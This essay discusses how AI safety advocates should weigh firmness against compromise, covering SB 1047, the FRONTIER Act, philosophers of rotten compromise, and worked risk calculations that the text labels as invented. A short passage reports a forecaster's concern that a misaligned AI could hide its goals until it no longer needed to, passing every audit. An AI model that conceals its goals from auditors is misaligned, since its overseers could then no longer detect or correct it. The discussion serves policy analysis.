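Advocates who ask only for what politicians seem ready to accept may never find out whether they guessed right. Soares makes this complaint about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By his account, the bill required little more than annual safety reports and barely hinted at extinction. He had advised the drafters to name the threat and write rules strict enough to address it. After the veto, a friend who had helped draft the bill concluded that a slightly weaker version might have become law.

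Soares drew the opposite lesson from what Sen. Ted Cruz and JD Vance said about AI regulation. Cruz said it would put the United States behind China, and Vance said it would protect established companies from new rivals. Neither addressed the claim that everyone might die, so Soares concluded that they had never heard it. He also thinks the bill was so mild that its supporters looked insincere, since people who expect extinction would ask for more than an annual report. He concedes that he and his friend each read the same events as confirming what they already thought.

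Shlegeris replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack. He asked whom it could have won over, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill surely would not have switched sides. Soares named no one, but recalled telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, and would matter more if it passed.

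Shlegeris has the better argument about votes. But Soares wanted to know how politicians respond when they read in a bill, in plain terms, that AI could kill everyone. The reaction to SB 1047 could not have shown this, because the bill hardly mentioned that danger.

ControlAI has raised the danger of extinction with British lawmakers. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign, says experts had warned that extinction and binding rules were outside the Overton window, the range of views a politician can voice without seeming extreme. According to Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them supported the campaign. He found persuading them the easiest step, because most had never heard of the danger and cared about it once they had.

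One commenter counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112. The commenter looked up five of them and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. The others had said nothing about AI, or had talked about subjects such as deepfakes and data centers. Another reader said that signing a vague statement is different from passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour replied that he was showing only that the experts had misjudged what politicians would listen to.

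The signatures do support that. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, went beyond signing and introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti says the bill has cross-party support. No one yet knows how many of the 112 would vote for such a law if doing so hurt them.

### Two goals under one name

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, thinks that people who call themselves safety advocates fall into two camps with incompatible goals. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) writes that Camp A considers superintelligence inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely, while Camp B wants nobody to race toward it. Members of both camps signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 Tegmark invited the heads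 of all the leading American AI companies to sign a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and none did.

A joint platform could hide this disagreement from policymakers. For example, both camps might support published safety plans, but Camp A would see them as part of building superintelligence well, while Camp B would see them as a poor substitute for not building it. A politician who heard the same request from both camps could easily conclude that safety advocates do not object to superintelligence. Tegmark says that most people, including top decision-makers, do not know that the two camps exist.

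He also says that Camp A tends to favor voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. The camps match these positions only loosely, since OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the New York and Illinois laws.

Several readers disliked the division. One worried that sorting people into sides would harden the sides. Another proposed a third group for people who want to fund work on both stopping the race and making superintelligence safe, because they are unsure whether either is possible. An opponent called that group fake because he thought nearly everyone who claimed to be in it supported racing in practice. A reader at OpenAI refused to sign the 2025 statement, arguing that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is and that a prohibition would push companies and countries to develop it secretly. Tegmark thinks experts can settle the definitions once there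 is political will for a ban.

Even if Tegmark has divided people correctly, the two camps can still bargain. Camp B could support the same audit law as Camp A while saying openly that it would prefer a ban. Tegmark's argument is stronger against a shared statement of aims so vague that both camps can sign it.

### When a weak agreement does harm

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) worries that the usual political process will turn most laws meant to keep humanity alive into "ineffective compromises". These compromises might waste everyone's time, and some advocates of firmness think they can also leave people worse off than no deal would.

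Soares believes SB 1047 did some of this damage without becoming law, and puts its effect between neutral and quite bad. Its supporters asked for annual reports, which implied that such reports could more or less deal with the problem, and they left out extinction, which implied that nobody could mention it and be taken seriously. He suspects the fight also turned Cruz, Vance and some prominent Democrats against AI regulation. He also thinks advocates who warn a member of Congress about bioterrorism one year will have less credibility when they return the next year to say that everyone is going to die.

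Leahy and Gabe saw a similar effect from voluntary promises. They write that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the idea of a scaling policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. ARC, a research group that promoted such policies, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Supporters of a moratorium then had to argue against something that already sounded like a reasonable compromise.

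Shlegeris disagreed about SB 1047. He thought it would have reduced the risk of AI taking control, though it fell well short of what he wanted. Both men offered only impressions, and Soares says his verdict depends on which later events one blames on the bill. The harm is easier to show when a law's text causes it, as it would with preemption.

### Speech, demands and refusal

Advocates can hold firm in three ways. They can say plainly that they expect extinction while supporting any useful law on offer. They can accept a weaker law but keep asking for everything they want. Or they can oppose any law that falls short of their demands. Many who sound as if they would reject every compromise would accept a partial measure.

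In his essay, Soares asks only for firmness in speech. He says courage is compatible with telling a senator who disagrees, "we can work together in areas where our interests overlap".

MIRI is also firm in its demands. It wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide and believes nothing less will prevent extinction. In what it calls a less dramatic request, it asks governments and companies in the meantime to prepare an off switch so they can stop later if they decide to. Barnett and Scher make this their main request because they see too little political will for a halt now. So MIRI, which many people regard as the model of firmness, is asking for a partial measure, though a demanding one that would need international controls on computing power.

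The Future of Life Institute takes a similar position. After world leaders discussed superintelligence at the United Nations, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. Miotti is less receptive to pacing, and ControlAI has given congressional offices a draft bill that would ban superintelligence while allowing other AI development. But he can consider a measure useless without campaigning against it. Alfour would put off "practical compromises" until all politicians have learned about the danger, but he does not rule them out.

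Leahy and Gabe come closest to refusing compromise. They want safety advocates to agree publicly on a plan and pursue it "without compromising on our beliefs", and they treat scaling policies as an obstacle. Those policies were voluntary promises by companies, however, and Leahy and Gabe do not say in their essay whether they would oppose a binding audit law.

### Overconfidence and isolation

Some people want safety-minded employees to quit AI companies, and want companies and countries to stop building AI even if rivals carry on. In 2022, Scott Alexander saw little case for turning on the companies. He now supports a global pause but opposes this strategy, which he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) summarizes and disputes Alexander's argument.

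Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, which would leave much of humanity's chance of avoiding doom with companies that take the danger seriously. He thinks a campaign for unilateral stopping would damage this fallback. He puts the overall risk of doom at 25 percent, and gives a really good version of the fallback a better than 90 percent chance of working. On those estimates, damaging it would lose a great deal. The loss would be small only if the fallback were almost certain to fail, so holding firm in this way requires a lot of confidence that it would.

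Mowshowitz agrees that the fallback matters because the situation is so uncertain, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He still expects reasonable forms of the strategy to help on balance, and says few people hold the strict version. Overconfidence is a problem on the other side too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve the safety problem alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

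Soares was overconfident about how many people agree with him. He wrote in the comments that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the danger was really small, and readers replied by citing educated skeptics who put it at about 1 percent or less. Barnett and Scher argue that people could support an off switch without agreeing about extinction, because it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous technology.

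Another commenter on Soares's essay, working from a risk of about 25 percent, was unwilling to simply tell people that the race should stop. He pointed out that leftists in Iran had been right that the Shah's regime was intolerable, but it could end in many ways, some of them terrible. A movement to stop AI, he argued, might also make things worse. A reader replied that people with such reservations often tell outsiders they prefer to continue with safeguards, without mentioning that they wish everyone would stop. The commenter admitted he had done this and resolved to state the wish more often, but he still would not demand a halt without knowing what kind. The exchange therefore supported being firm about stating that wish more than being firm about demanding a halt.

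People who hold firm may also end up without allies. An animal advocate who read Leahy and Gabe's essay doubted that other social movements would have made progress without adapting to people's existing views. Someone replied that those movements asked people to care about others, while the AI safety movement asks them not to kill everyone, including themselves. The advocate answered that higher stakes don't change which tactics work, though an uncompromising demand may suit a cause that already has very wide agreement.

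Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn public anxiety and anger into political action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Its writer asks why laws have not followed, and has the impression that safety advocates talk mostly about catastrophe. Soares has nearly the opposite complaint. Both could be right if advocates warn the public about extinction but talk to legislators about bioweapons.

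MIRI expects that some people will discount its views or stop inviting it to meetings, at least for a while. It accepts this because many other organizations already build coalitions and trade favors, and it thinks too few state the whole message. This reasoning depends on those organizations continuing to bargain, and on MIRI's bluntness not getting them excluded from meetings too.

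## The case for trading some points and refusing others

MIRI leaves the bargaining to other groups, which need to know when to refuse a deal. People could agree with Bullock that one bad clause can ruin a good bill, as he thought preemption ruined the June draft, and still disagree about which clauses are that bad. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which compromises to refuse, mostly with war and slavery in mind.

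### Margalit's rotten compromises

Margalit thinks people hold two pictures of politics at once. In one, politics resembles a market, where people can trade anything, so compromise is always possible even when it is unwise. In the other, politics resembles religion, and anyone who bargains over something holy betrays it. He would allow compromise on most political questions and rule it out on a few.

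In a clear case of compromise, Margalit writes, each side believes it could win everything with enough effort, but the two are deadlocked and make concessions to break the deadlock. Neither coerces the other, and each shows some recognition of the other's point of view. A rotten compromise is an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order in which systematic cruelty and humiliation are permanent features. He defines cruelty as willfully causing pain and distress, and humiliation as treating human beings as though they were not human. The victims usually have no part in the negotiations. Margalit singles out such regimes because he thinks morality rests on our shared humanity, so a regime that denies that humanity attacks morality as a whole.

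Margalit concludes that the Munich agreement was rotten for another reason, which is that Hitler signed it. By 1938 it should have been clear that Nazism rejected the idea of shared humanity, and he thinks nobody should have made a pact with it. He imagines that Walther Rathenau, a statesman of the democratic Weimar Republic, had demanded the same territory because three million Sudeten Germans had a right to self-determination. That argument might have been mistaken, but it would not have been shameful. Chamberlain's wish for peace wasn't shameful either, and trusting Hitler was an error of judgment.

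This argument would be hard to use against AI companies. A developer who thinks extinction is unlikely may be reckless, but that is very different from rejecting shared humanity. Margalit also warns against treating every dispute as another Munich. When Egypt's President Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, called him "Mussolini on the Nile" and overreacted.

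Margalit's example of an agreement that might be rotten in its content is the US Constitution, which protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over people who had escaped. He asks whether the framers could have believed in good faith that forming the union would end slavery sooner. Even if they could, he sets a limit of one generation, because he holds that nobody may sacrifice people now living for the sake of later generations. James Madison disliked the twenty-year delay but defended it by arguing that the trade could have continued forever without the Constitution.

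In his 2005 lectures, Margalit wrote that this clause pushed his one-generation test to its limit. He was harsher in a later talk, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (Margalit, 2009), where he compared slavery to a cockroach that ruins a whole bowl of soup rather than a fly that can be picked out of ointment.

Margalit says that people should avoid rotten compromises "come what may", but he admits that this is an overstatement and that they should accept one if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. Wendt (2024), in *The limits of compromise*, quotes an example from Margalit's book. Adolf Eichmann offered to spare a million Hungarian Jews in return for ten thousand trucks, and Margalit would not have called accepting the offer rotten.

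### Whether the deal beats having none

Gutmann and Thompson would judge every agreement by Madison's question of whether it is better than what will happen without it. They allow exceptions. For example, someone might reasonably reject a health-care deal that improves the present system because it would prevent a better reform later or lead to something worse. But they point out that this objection is a prediction, and the deal's supporters can answer with their own.

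*Cockroaches and Compromise*, Starr's review of both books, describes their quarrel with Margalit. They ask why he should excuse a rotten compromise that ends an inhuman regime within a generation but not one that takes longer. They suggest that a deal might also deserve support if it made the regime less cruel or less likely to survive. In their view, Margalit offers at most a directional signal, not an absolute rule.

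Starr agrees that the one-generation limit is somewhat arbitrary. But he thinks a statesman who had absorbed Margalit's warnings would tremble before signing an agreement that let an inhuman regime continue, whereas Gutmann and Thompson give no sense that anything is forbidden. He suspects this is partly because they were thinking of ordinary democratic legislation.

Starr also objects to judging compromises one at a time. Congress has built American health care through a long series of compromises since 1954, and he thinks the result is the most complicated and expensive system in the world. Each step might have passed the improvement test when Congress took it.

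Neither book's account quite fits AI law. Negotiators bargain over audits and reporting deadlines in committee rooms, as they would over a tax bill. But some of them think the wrong bill could help end human life, which is worse than anything Margalit considers.

Gutmann and Thompson also draw on a fuller set of conditions from John Stuart Mill, a philosopher who served in Parliament. According to Starr's account of their reading, a compromise is defensible if it is too early for the measure you prefer and your opponents' position has some merit. The compromise should also preserve the progress already made, make future cooperation easier, and embody or recognize the principle you are trying to realize.

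### Agreements that are right to make and still wrong someone

A politician can make the best deal available and still owe someone an apology. Hall (2022), in *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands*, calls this a dirty compromise, in contrast to a rotten one. Suppose a party's candidates sign a public pledge to vote against a measure, then join a coalition after the election and vote for it because this lets them carry out more of their program. They may have chosen correctly, but voters who relied on the pledge still have a justified complaint, despite the good results.

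Hall thinks politicians can also do wrong by refusing. If a compromise would have prevented serious harm, those who blocked it share responsibility for the harm. He calls it "grave self-indulgence" to refuse a deal only because it makes one morally uncomfortable.

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to measure how far someone shares in another person's wrong. They define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, a wrong someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible. Someone who overlooks a wrong without affecting it is less than complicit.

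Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin became interested in complicity after a young soldier in a war zone asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their 2013 book, lists what determines how bad a contribution to wrongdoing is: how essential and how central it was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether anyone could reverse it. Lepora and Goodin do not think complicity is always wrong. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. They want people to notice that they have something to justify before they have gone too far to turn back.

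Wendt doubts that compromise needs special limits, because if it is wrong to kill, steal or lie, it is also wrong to accept a deal that requires you to do so. He thinks these prohibitions come before any weighing of benefits and harms, although high enough stakes may override them. Integrity, in his view, permits a group to refuse a good deal that conflicts with its deepest commitments but does not require it to. By that reasoning, MIRI could decline to endorse an audit law without implying that anyone who endorses it does wrong.

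### Three agreements

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, but we can apply their tests to three possible laws. The first would let a company build superintelligence if independent auditors certified that it had followed its safety plan. The second would require audits but take away the states' power to stop a dangerous model. The third would make companies publish their safety plans and would forbid nothing.

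Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would probably call the licence a rotten compromise, but it does not clearly meet Margalit's definition. He is concerned with regimes that willfully inflict pain and treat people as less than human. A company that kills everyone by accident has not set up a regime or intended anyone's suffering. His view might cover a superintelligence that kept people alive and degraded them, but the licence would only create a risk of that.

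Margalit's one-generation limit is more useful here. It would count against anyone who defended the gamble by pointing to vast benefits for people not yet born. But most accelerationists also promise cures and growth to people alive today, so they are not openly proposing to sacrifice one generation for another. His rule did not settle the question of deals with nuclear-armed tyrants, which is closer to AI risk than anything in his account of slavery. When asked about such deals in 2009, he said he had no general answer and would go case by case.

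Gutmann and Thompson's maxim favors the licence, because no federal law now stops a company from building superintelligence and a law that requires audits first is an improvement. The maxim would count against the licence only if the licence made a ban less likely. That could easily happen, since a company that had spent billions of dollars under a government licence would have a strong complaint if Congress then banned the work. The licence also fails one of Mill's conditions for anyone whose principle is that nobody should build superintelligence, because it embodies the opposite principle.

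Under Wendt's approach, we would ask whether supporting the licence breaks the ordinary rule against killing. That rule must cover some risks as well as certain deaths, since it forbids firing a gun into a crowd even if the bullet might miss. But it permits small risks, such as driving to work, so it cannot settle the matter between people who disagree about the odds. Those who put the chance of extinction at 25 percent will think supporting the licence is like firing the gun, while those who put it at one in a million will think it is like driving.

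Lepora and Goodin would probably treat a legislator who votes for the licence as complicit, but they might rank her fairly low on their scale. If the company would have built the same system without a licence, her vote was not essential to the disaster. Her vote would count for much more if investors had been waiting for the government's approval.

A federal law that stops states from regulating AI does worse on several of the tests than a law authorizing superintelligence, though it may look milder. Suppose California would have halted a dangerous model in 2029, but the federal law prevents it and disaster follows. The legislators who voted for that clause made an essential contribution to the disaster, because they removed the one thing that would have stopped it, and nobody could undo it afterward.

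This law is still not a rotten compromise in Margalit's sense, though it might be what he calls a "shabby" one, which is bad but which people need not avoid at all costs. His image of the cockroach is still helpful because audits and preemption would arrive in one bill, and a legislator who dislikes the preemption clause cannot remove it after the vote.

Gutmann and Thompson would compare the audits gained with the state powers lost. If no state would have used its power, giving it up loses nothing. If a state might have used it, the law could improve matters this year but prevent a greater improvement later, which is the exception they allow. The law would also fail Mill's test if it canceled state protections already in force.

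Wendt discusses a stricter rule from the philosopher Simon May, who argues that politicians may make concessions on racial equality only to gain more racial equality. A safety advocate could apply the same rule to extinction risk. She could then give up a state's power to halt models in exchange for a stronger federal power, but not for data-center permits or a promise that a super-PAC will leave her allies alone. Wendt argues that May's rule is an ordinary moral limit that isn't specific to compromise, but a negotiator can use it either way.

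Even a good version of this trade could be morally compromising. A governor who promised voters to keep the state's AI law and then supported a federal replacement would owe them an explanation, even if the replacement was safer.

The transparency law passes most of the tests for an acceptable compromise. Requiring a company to publish its safety plan does not maintain a cruel regime or require anyone to kill. The law is a little better than no law, and it preserves the progress already made. It does not help the company build anything, so a legislator who votes for it is hardly complicit in what the company does. The remaining objection is that it might block a stronger law or make what it leaves out seem acceptable.

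### What it means to legitimize something

People who oppose weak deals often say they legitimize building superintelligence. Margalit thinks every full compromise legitimizes the other side's point of view. In his 2009 talk he said that Spain would find it harder to accept ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, as a negotiating partner than to make any particular concession to it. Bargaining with an enemy takes what he calls empathy, an effort to understand the enemy's concerns from the inside without having to share them.

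So an advocate who bargains with OpenAI accepts that the company's wish to build advanced AI deserves an answer, but not that building it is permissible. The licence would go further, because the government would declare building it lawful on certain conditions. The transparency law wouldn't declare this, though a company might advertise its compliance as if it did.

In *Compromise and Representative Government*, Kirshner (2018) doubts that political deals express even this much recognition, because politicians make them and the people they represent might have refused. F. W. de Klerk, for example, agreed to end apartheid while many South Africans still did not respect their fellow citizens. By the same reasoning, a vote in Congress for audits would not show that Americans had come to accept the race to superintelligence. Voters and officials might still interpret the vote as acceptance,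 as Leahy and Gabe believe they did with company pledges, but finding out would require evidence about how people react.

### Consenting to a risk and failing to prevent it

The best argument for refusing the licence is that an advocate who supports it has agreed to the danger of building superintelligence. If she refuses and a company builds it anyway, the company has put everyone in danger, and she has only failed to stop it. Most people think taking part in a wrong is worse than failing to prevent one, so perhaps she should refuse even if the licence would make everyone somewhat safer.

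Lepora's answer to the soldier is a problem for this argument. She did not consent to rape by telling him to use a condom, and refusing to answer would have protected nobody. An advocate could say the same about audits: "You should not build this at all, but if you do, let inspectors in." Much depends on how the law is written. A ban on training such a system without an audit adds a duty to an activity that is already legal, but a law that allows any company that passes an audit to build superintelligence grants permission, which a court could later treat as a defense.

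High enough stakes can also outweigh the distinction. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 percent without the licence and 15 percent with it, and the licence has no effect on later laws. With about eight billion people alive, the licence would save 400 million lives on average. An advocate who refused it to avoid complicity would have to justify herself to everyone she could have made safer. Much smaller stakes can override Wendt's prohibitions.

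The lack of consent from the people superintelligence could kill is a good reason to object to building it, but helps much less in choosing between an audited project and an unaudited one. Arguably, no advocate or senator has the right to consent for everyone else, just as a patient can accept a risky operation for herself but not for her neighbors. Kirshner's point about representatives strengthens this objection, since politicians often strike deals at the expense of people who are not represented in the negotiations, and most of the people at risk cannot vote in American elections. But those people did not consent to the no-deal outcome either.

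The distinction matters more when a deal requires the advocate to give something up. According to Hall, Lepora and Goodin hold the parties to a compromise responsible for what they agree not to do, as well as for what they agree to do. Suppose the companies accept audits on condition that safety groups stop campaigning for a ban. A group that signs has promised not to try to prevent the danger, which goes further than failing to prevent it. If the group supports the same audits without making that promise, it can keep demanding a ban. A legislator who gives up a state's power to intervene as part of a deal has likewise agreed not to prevent the danger.

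### Terms to settle before talks begin

Before negotiations start, a group could agree on a short written list of terms it will not accept. Late in a negotiation, people have spent months on a bill and want it to pass, so they can easily persuade themselves that one more concession is tolerable. Lepora and Goodin's advice to notice complicity early supports settling the list while refusing is still easy.

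Gutmann and Thompson think it is a mistake to fix limits in advance, because nobody can foresee what a long negotiation will produce and a fixed limit may rule out a deal both sides would have welcomed. They also reject the common advice to compromise on interests but never on principles. Politicians nearly always realize their principles only in part, so that rule would exclude far too many good agreements. A rule that "safety is not negotiable" would have the same effect, because every clause in an AI bill concerns safety.

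A better list would name specific terms that take away the ability to change course. Wendt mentions the philosopher Arthur Kuflik, who asked whether moral principles could yield a fixed list of "nonnegotiable" demands. One candidate was freedom from complete and irrevocable enslavement. People can revise most bad bargains, but not one that removes their power to revise it. For AI, a list on that model might rule out any deal that contains:

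- a legal right to build superintelligence, or immunity from lawsuits over the harm it does;
- the loss of a state's power to halt a dangerous model, unless a federal official gains a power at least as strong;
- a promise by supporters to stop asking for stricter laws;
- a rule that keeps auditors from warning officials about a danger they find.

The list leaves much open to bargaining, including how often auditors visit, how large the fines are and which companies the law covers. A group following it could also accept the transparency law, though it might decide that law was not worth its time.

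Applying such a list to the FRONTIER Act would still require much judgment. One advocate might consider the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power a fair exchange for the July text's limits on the states. Another might object that the Secretary could act only against an "imminent" catastrophe, while a state could have acted sooner. Trahan's rewrite with floor preemption would avoid this disagreement.

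A group also has to decide whether to publish its list. In 1977 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt told the Israeli parliament that his country's land was not open to bargaining or even argument. Margalit thinks the gamble succeeded, but he considers such language dangerous because it is so hard to take back. A public list can make a refusal more believable, but it can also trap a group that later finds an unexpected way to settle. Some negotiators would be tempted to add demands they don't care about so they can trade them away. Hall describes the usual view that such sham commitments are deceptive and can undermine the other side's consent, though he doubts that a politician who fights hard for her constituents can always be completely open.

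Margalit's exception for preventing something worse should apply to the list too. Suppose a company were a year from superintelligence, and the only bill that could pass in time would license the work but let inspectors halt it if they found it dangerous. Such a licence is the first item on the list, but an advocate who believed the inspectors would use their power should still accept the bill.

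## Does half the policy buy half the safety?

Whether an audit law is worth having depends partly on how the risk of catastrophe falls as policy gets stricter. It might fall steadily, so that each new measure helps about as much as the last. It might hardly move until policy is strict enough and then drop sharply. Or the first few measures might bring most of the reduction, with later ones adding less.

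The figures below are invented to show these three shapes. They start from a 20 percent chance of extinction, and each row adds a measure to the ones above it.

| Law in force | Steady | Threshold | Early gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Incident reports | 17% | 20% | 13% |
| Independent audits | 13% | 20% | 9% |
| Emergency stop power | 9% | 20% | 7% |
| Ban on superintelligence | 5% | 5% | 5% |

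On the steady view, incident reports help because engineers fix the faults they read about, and audits help because outsiders find faults the company missed. On the threshold view, neither matters much, because the company still builds the system that kills everyone. Stop powers would also do nothing on the threshold view if officials never used them, but they would have the same effect as a ban if officials used them in time and against every developer. On the early-gains view, the milder measures have already removed most of the danger, so a ban reduces the risk by only two more points and requires much greater sacrifices.

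### Why people expect different shapes

According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, the safety plan Google published in April 2025 is the best from any leading AI company, but it depends on at least eight conditions and fails if any one of them doesn't hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition independently has a 50 percent chance of holding. The plan then has a 1 in 256 chance of working, or about 0.4 percent. A law that guaranteed one condition would raise that chance to 0.8 percent, and a law that guaranteed four would raise it to about 6 percent. If seven were already guaranteed, guaranteeing the eighth would raise it from 50 percent to 100. This is close to the threshold shape, since nearly all the benefit comes from the last few conditions secured.

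Now suppose a company has eight safeguards and needs only one to work. If each fails half the time, one leaves half the risk, two leave a quarter and three leave an eighth, so the first few provide nearly all the benefit. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a plan that relies on overlapping checks of this kind. Auditors would examine a model several times during its development, using many methods at once. If they saw signs of misalignment, meaning goals its developers did not intend, the company would rewind part of the training and try again.

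The second calculation works only if the safeguards fail independently. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect many safeguards to hold. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, better AI also makes deception easier to detect, and many defenses, such as financial controls, lie outside the model. They also expect companies to test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones.

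Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that a capable AI with the wrong goals might recognize the problem and hide it until it no longer needed to (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). That concealment would let the system pass every audit, so eight safeguards would protect people little better than one.

In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence by a decade, one commenter put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control at 98 percent if the leading companies carry on roughly as they have. The commenter thought regulating research "in complicated ways" while letting it continue would barely lower the risk, and preferred to dissolve the companies. The commenter had only skimmed the plan, but the objection applies to almost any plan that leaves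 the companies running.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has put numbers on a less extreme view. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 75 percent if almost nobody works to prevent one, and at 7 percent under strong international cooperation that allows ten years for safety work. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports his estimate of 45 percent for something like today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. By these estimates, a small team at each company would remove 30 percentage points of risk, and moving from there to strong international cooperation would remove another 38.

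These figures contradict the threshold view, but they are one person's judgment, and he has since revised the risk under the international plan to 19 percent, which cuts the gain from 38 points to 26. The figures also measure effort, and a law can pass without increasing it. An audit law that forced every company to hire and listen to a competent safety team might achieve much of the early gain, while a law that made companies publish plans they already had would probably achieve very little.

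Some evidence suggests that fairly easy improvements remain. In the same essay, Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague, says he knows of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, that would remove much of the problem. He has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will bother to adopt. The research group SaferAI gives Anthropic the highest safety score of any developer, at 35 percent, and calculates that a company that copied every good practice already in use somewhere would score 59 percent. A law could require those practices. But a safety score does not measure extinction risk, and the essay concedes that nobody reliably knows how to align a superintelligence.

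### A worked example

In another invented example, the risk of extinction is 20 percent. A partial measure, such as an audit law, has a 60 percent chance of passing and would cut the risk to 18 percent. The full measure, such as a ban, has a 10 percent chance of passing and would cut it to 5 percent. We can value each strategy by how many percentage points it would remove from the risk on average.

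| Strategy | Average reduction in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Try only for the partial measure | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Try only for the full measure | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 |
| Try for the partial measure first, then the full one | 15*q* + 1.2(1 − *q*) |
| Try for the full measure first, then fall back on the partial one | 1.5 + 1.8*s* |

In the third row, *q* is the chance that the full measure can still pass later. If it passes, it removes 15 points whatever came before. Otherwise, the advocate still has the 1.2 points from trying for the partial measure. In the fourth row, *s* is the chance of getting the partial measure after the full one has failed. The full measure fails nine times in ten and the partial one removes two points, which gives 1.8*s*.

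If the advocate could try for only one, the ban would be slightly better, even though it is one-sixth as likely to pass. But most advocates can try for both. If settling for audits leaves the chance of a ban, *q*, at 10 percent, taking the audits first is worth 2.58 points. This beats an all-or-nothing stand as long as *q* stays above about 2.2 percent, so the audit law would have to cut the ban's chances by nearly four-fifths before standing firm became the better strategy.

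Most firm advocates could still accept audits after losing the vote on a ban, so they would not end up with nothing. If Congress were just as willing to pass audits then, *s* would be 60 percent and the firm strategy would also be worth 2.58 points. The order of the two attempts makes no difference unless one affects the other. If the demand for a ban antagonized legislators and *s* fell to 30 percent, the firm strategy would drop to 2.04 points, and taking the audits first would be better whenever *q* was above about 6 percent.

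Firmness might also make the ban itself more likely. In this example, raising its chance from 10 to 12 percent would make up for a fall in *s* from 60 to 45 percent. An advocate could therefore lose much goodwill on audits and still break even, provided that the campaign raised the chance of a ban. Historical and experimental evidence is needed to judge whether partial agreements lower *q* and whether firm demands lower *s*.

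The answer also depends heavily on the two-point cut, which, out of a possible 15, is closer to the threshold shape than to the others. If audits and incident reports together brought the risk down to 9 percent, as in the early-gains column, trying for them would be worth 6.6 points even if it made a ban impossible. In the steady column, it would be worth 4.2. Trying for the partial measure beats an all-or-nothing stand whatever the value of *q*, as long as the measure removes more than 2.5 points.

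If the partial measure removes no risk, the path is worth only 15*q*, which is a gain if *q* rises above 10 percent and a loss if it falls below. So someone who thinks audits protect nobody could still support them because they believe alarming audit reports would help pass a ban.

The formula uses the same *q* whether or not the partial measure passes. But crowding out, in which a small step reduces the chance of a larger one, probably happens mostly when the small step becomes law. If passing audits eliminated the chance of a ban but failing to pass them left it at 10 percent, trying for audits first would be worth 1.8 points, which is still better than 1.5. The formula also assumes that Congress gets a second vote. If superintelligence arrives before that vote, *q* and *s* are both zero, and the advocate is back to comparing 1.2 with 1.5.

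Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. Insurers can estimate car accidents from past accidents and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but there is nothing comparable for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Their objection applies to anyone who treats the 20 percent as a measurement, but the conclusions about *q* don't depend on that figure. They depend on how large the partial measure's effect is relative to the full measure's. If the baseline were 2 percent and every reduction were a tenth as large, audits first would still be the better choice whenever *q* was above 2.2 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody can be sure whether a policy will raise or lower the risk. This objection is harder to answer because the example assumes that the partial measure never makes things worse.

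### What the size of the catastrophe changes

The size of the catastrophe gives no reason to prefer firmness over compromise, or the reverse, though people who fear extinction sometimes feel that the stakes are too high for compromise. With eight billion people alive, 1.2 percentage points of extinction risk is 96 million lives on average, 1.5 points is 120 million and 2.58 points is about 206 million. If the worst possible disaster killed eight million people, each figure would be a thousand times smaller, but their order would be the same. Counting future generations would multiply all the figures and also leave their order unchanged.

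Calling extinction infinitely bad doesn't help either. Any chance of preventing it would then have infinite value, so a strategy worth 1.2 points would be as good as one worth 2.58. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that calculations with infinities tend to produce absurd results, as this one does.

High stakes do justify accepting more harm from a policy. Suppose a ban delayed medical research and ten million people died as a result. If the ban cut the risk of losing eight billion people by 15 percentage points, it would save 1.2 billion lives on average, and the delay would be worth it. If the worst possible AI disaster would kill 50 million people, the same reduction would save only 7.5 million, and the ban would do more harm than good. So the stakes can determine whether an advocate should want a ban at all, but not whether refusing an audit law is a good way to get one.

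### Buying time, and the second best

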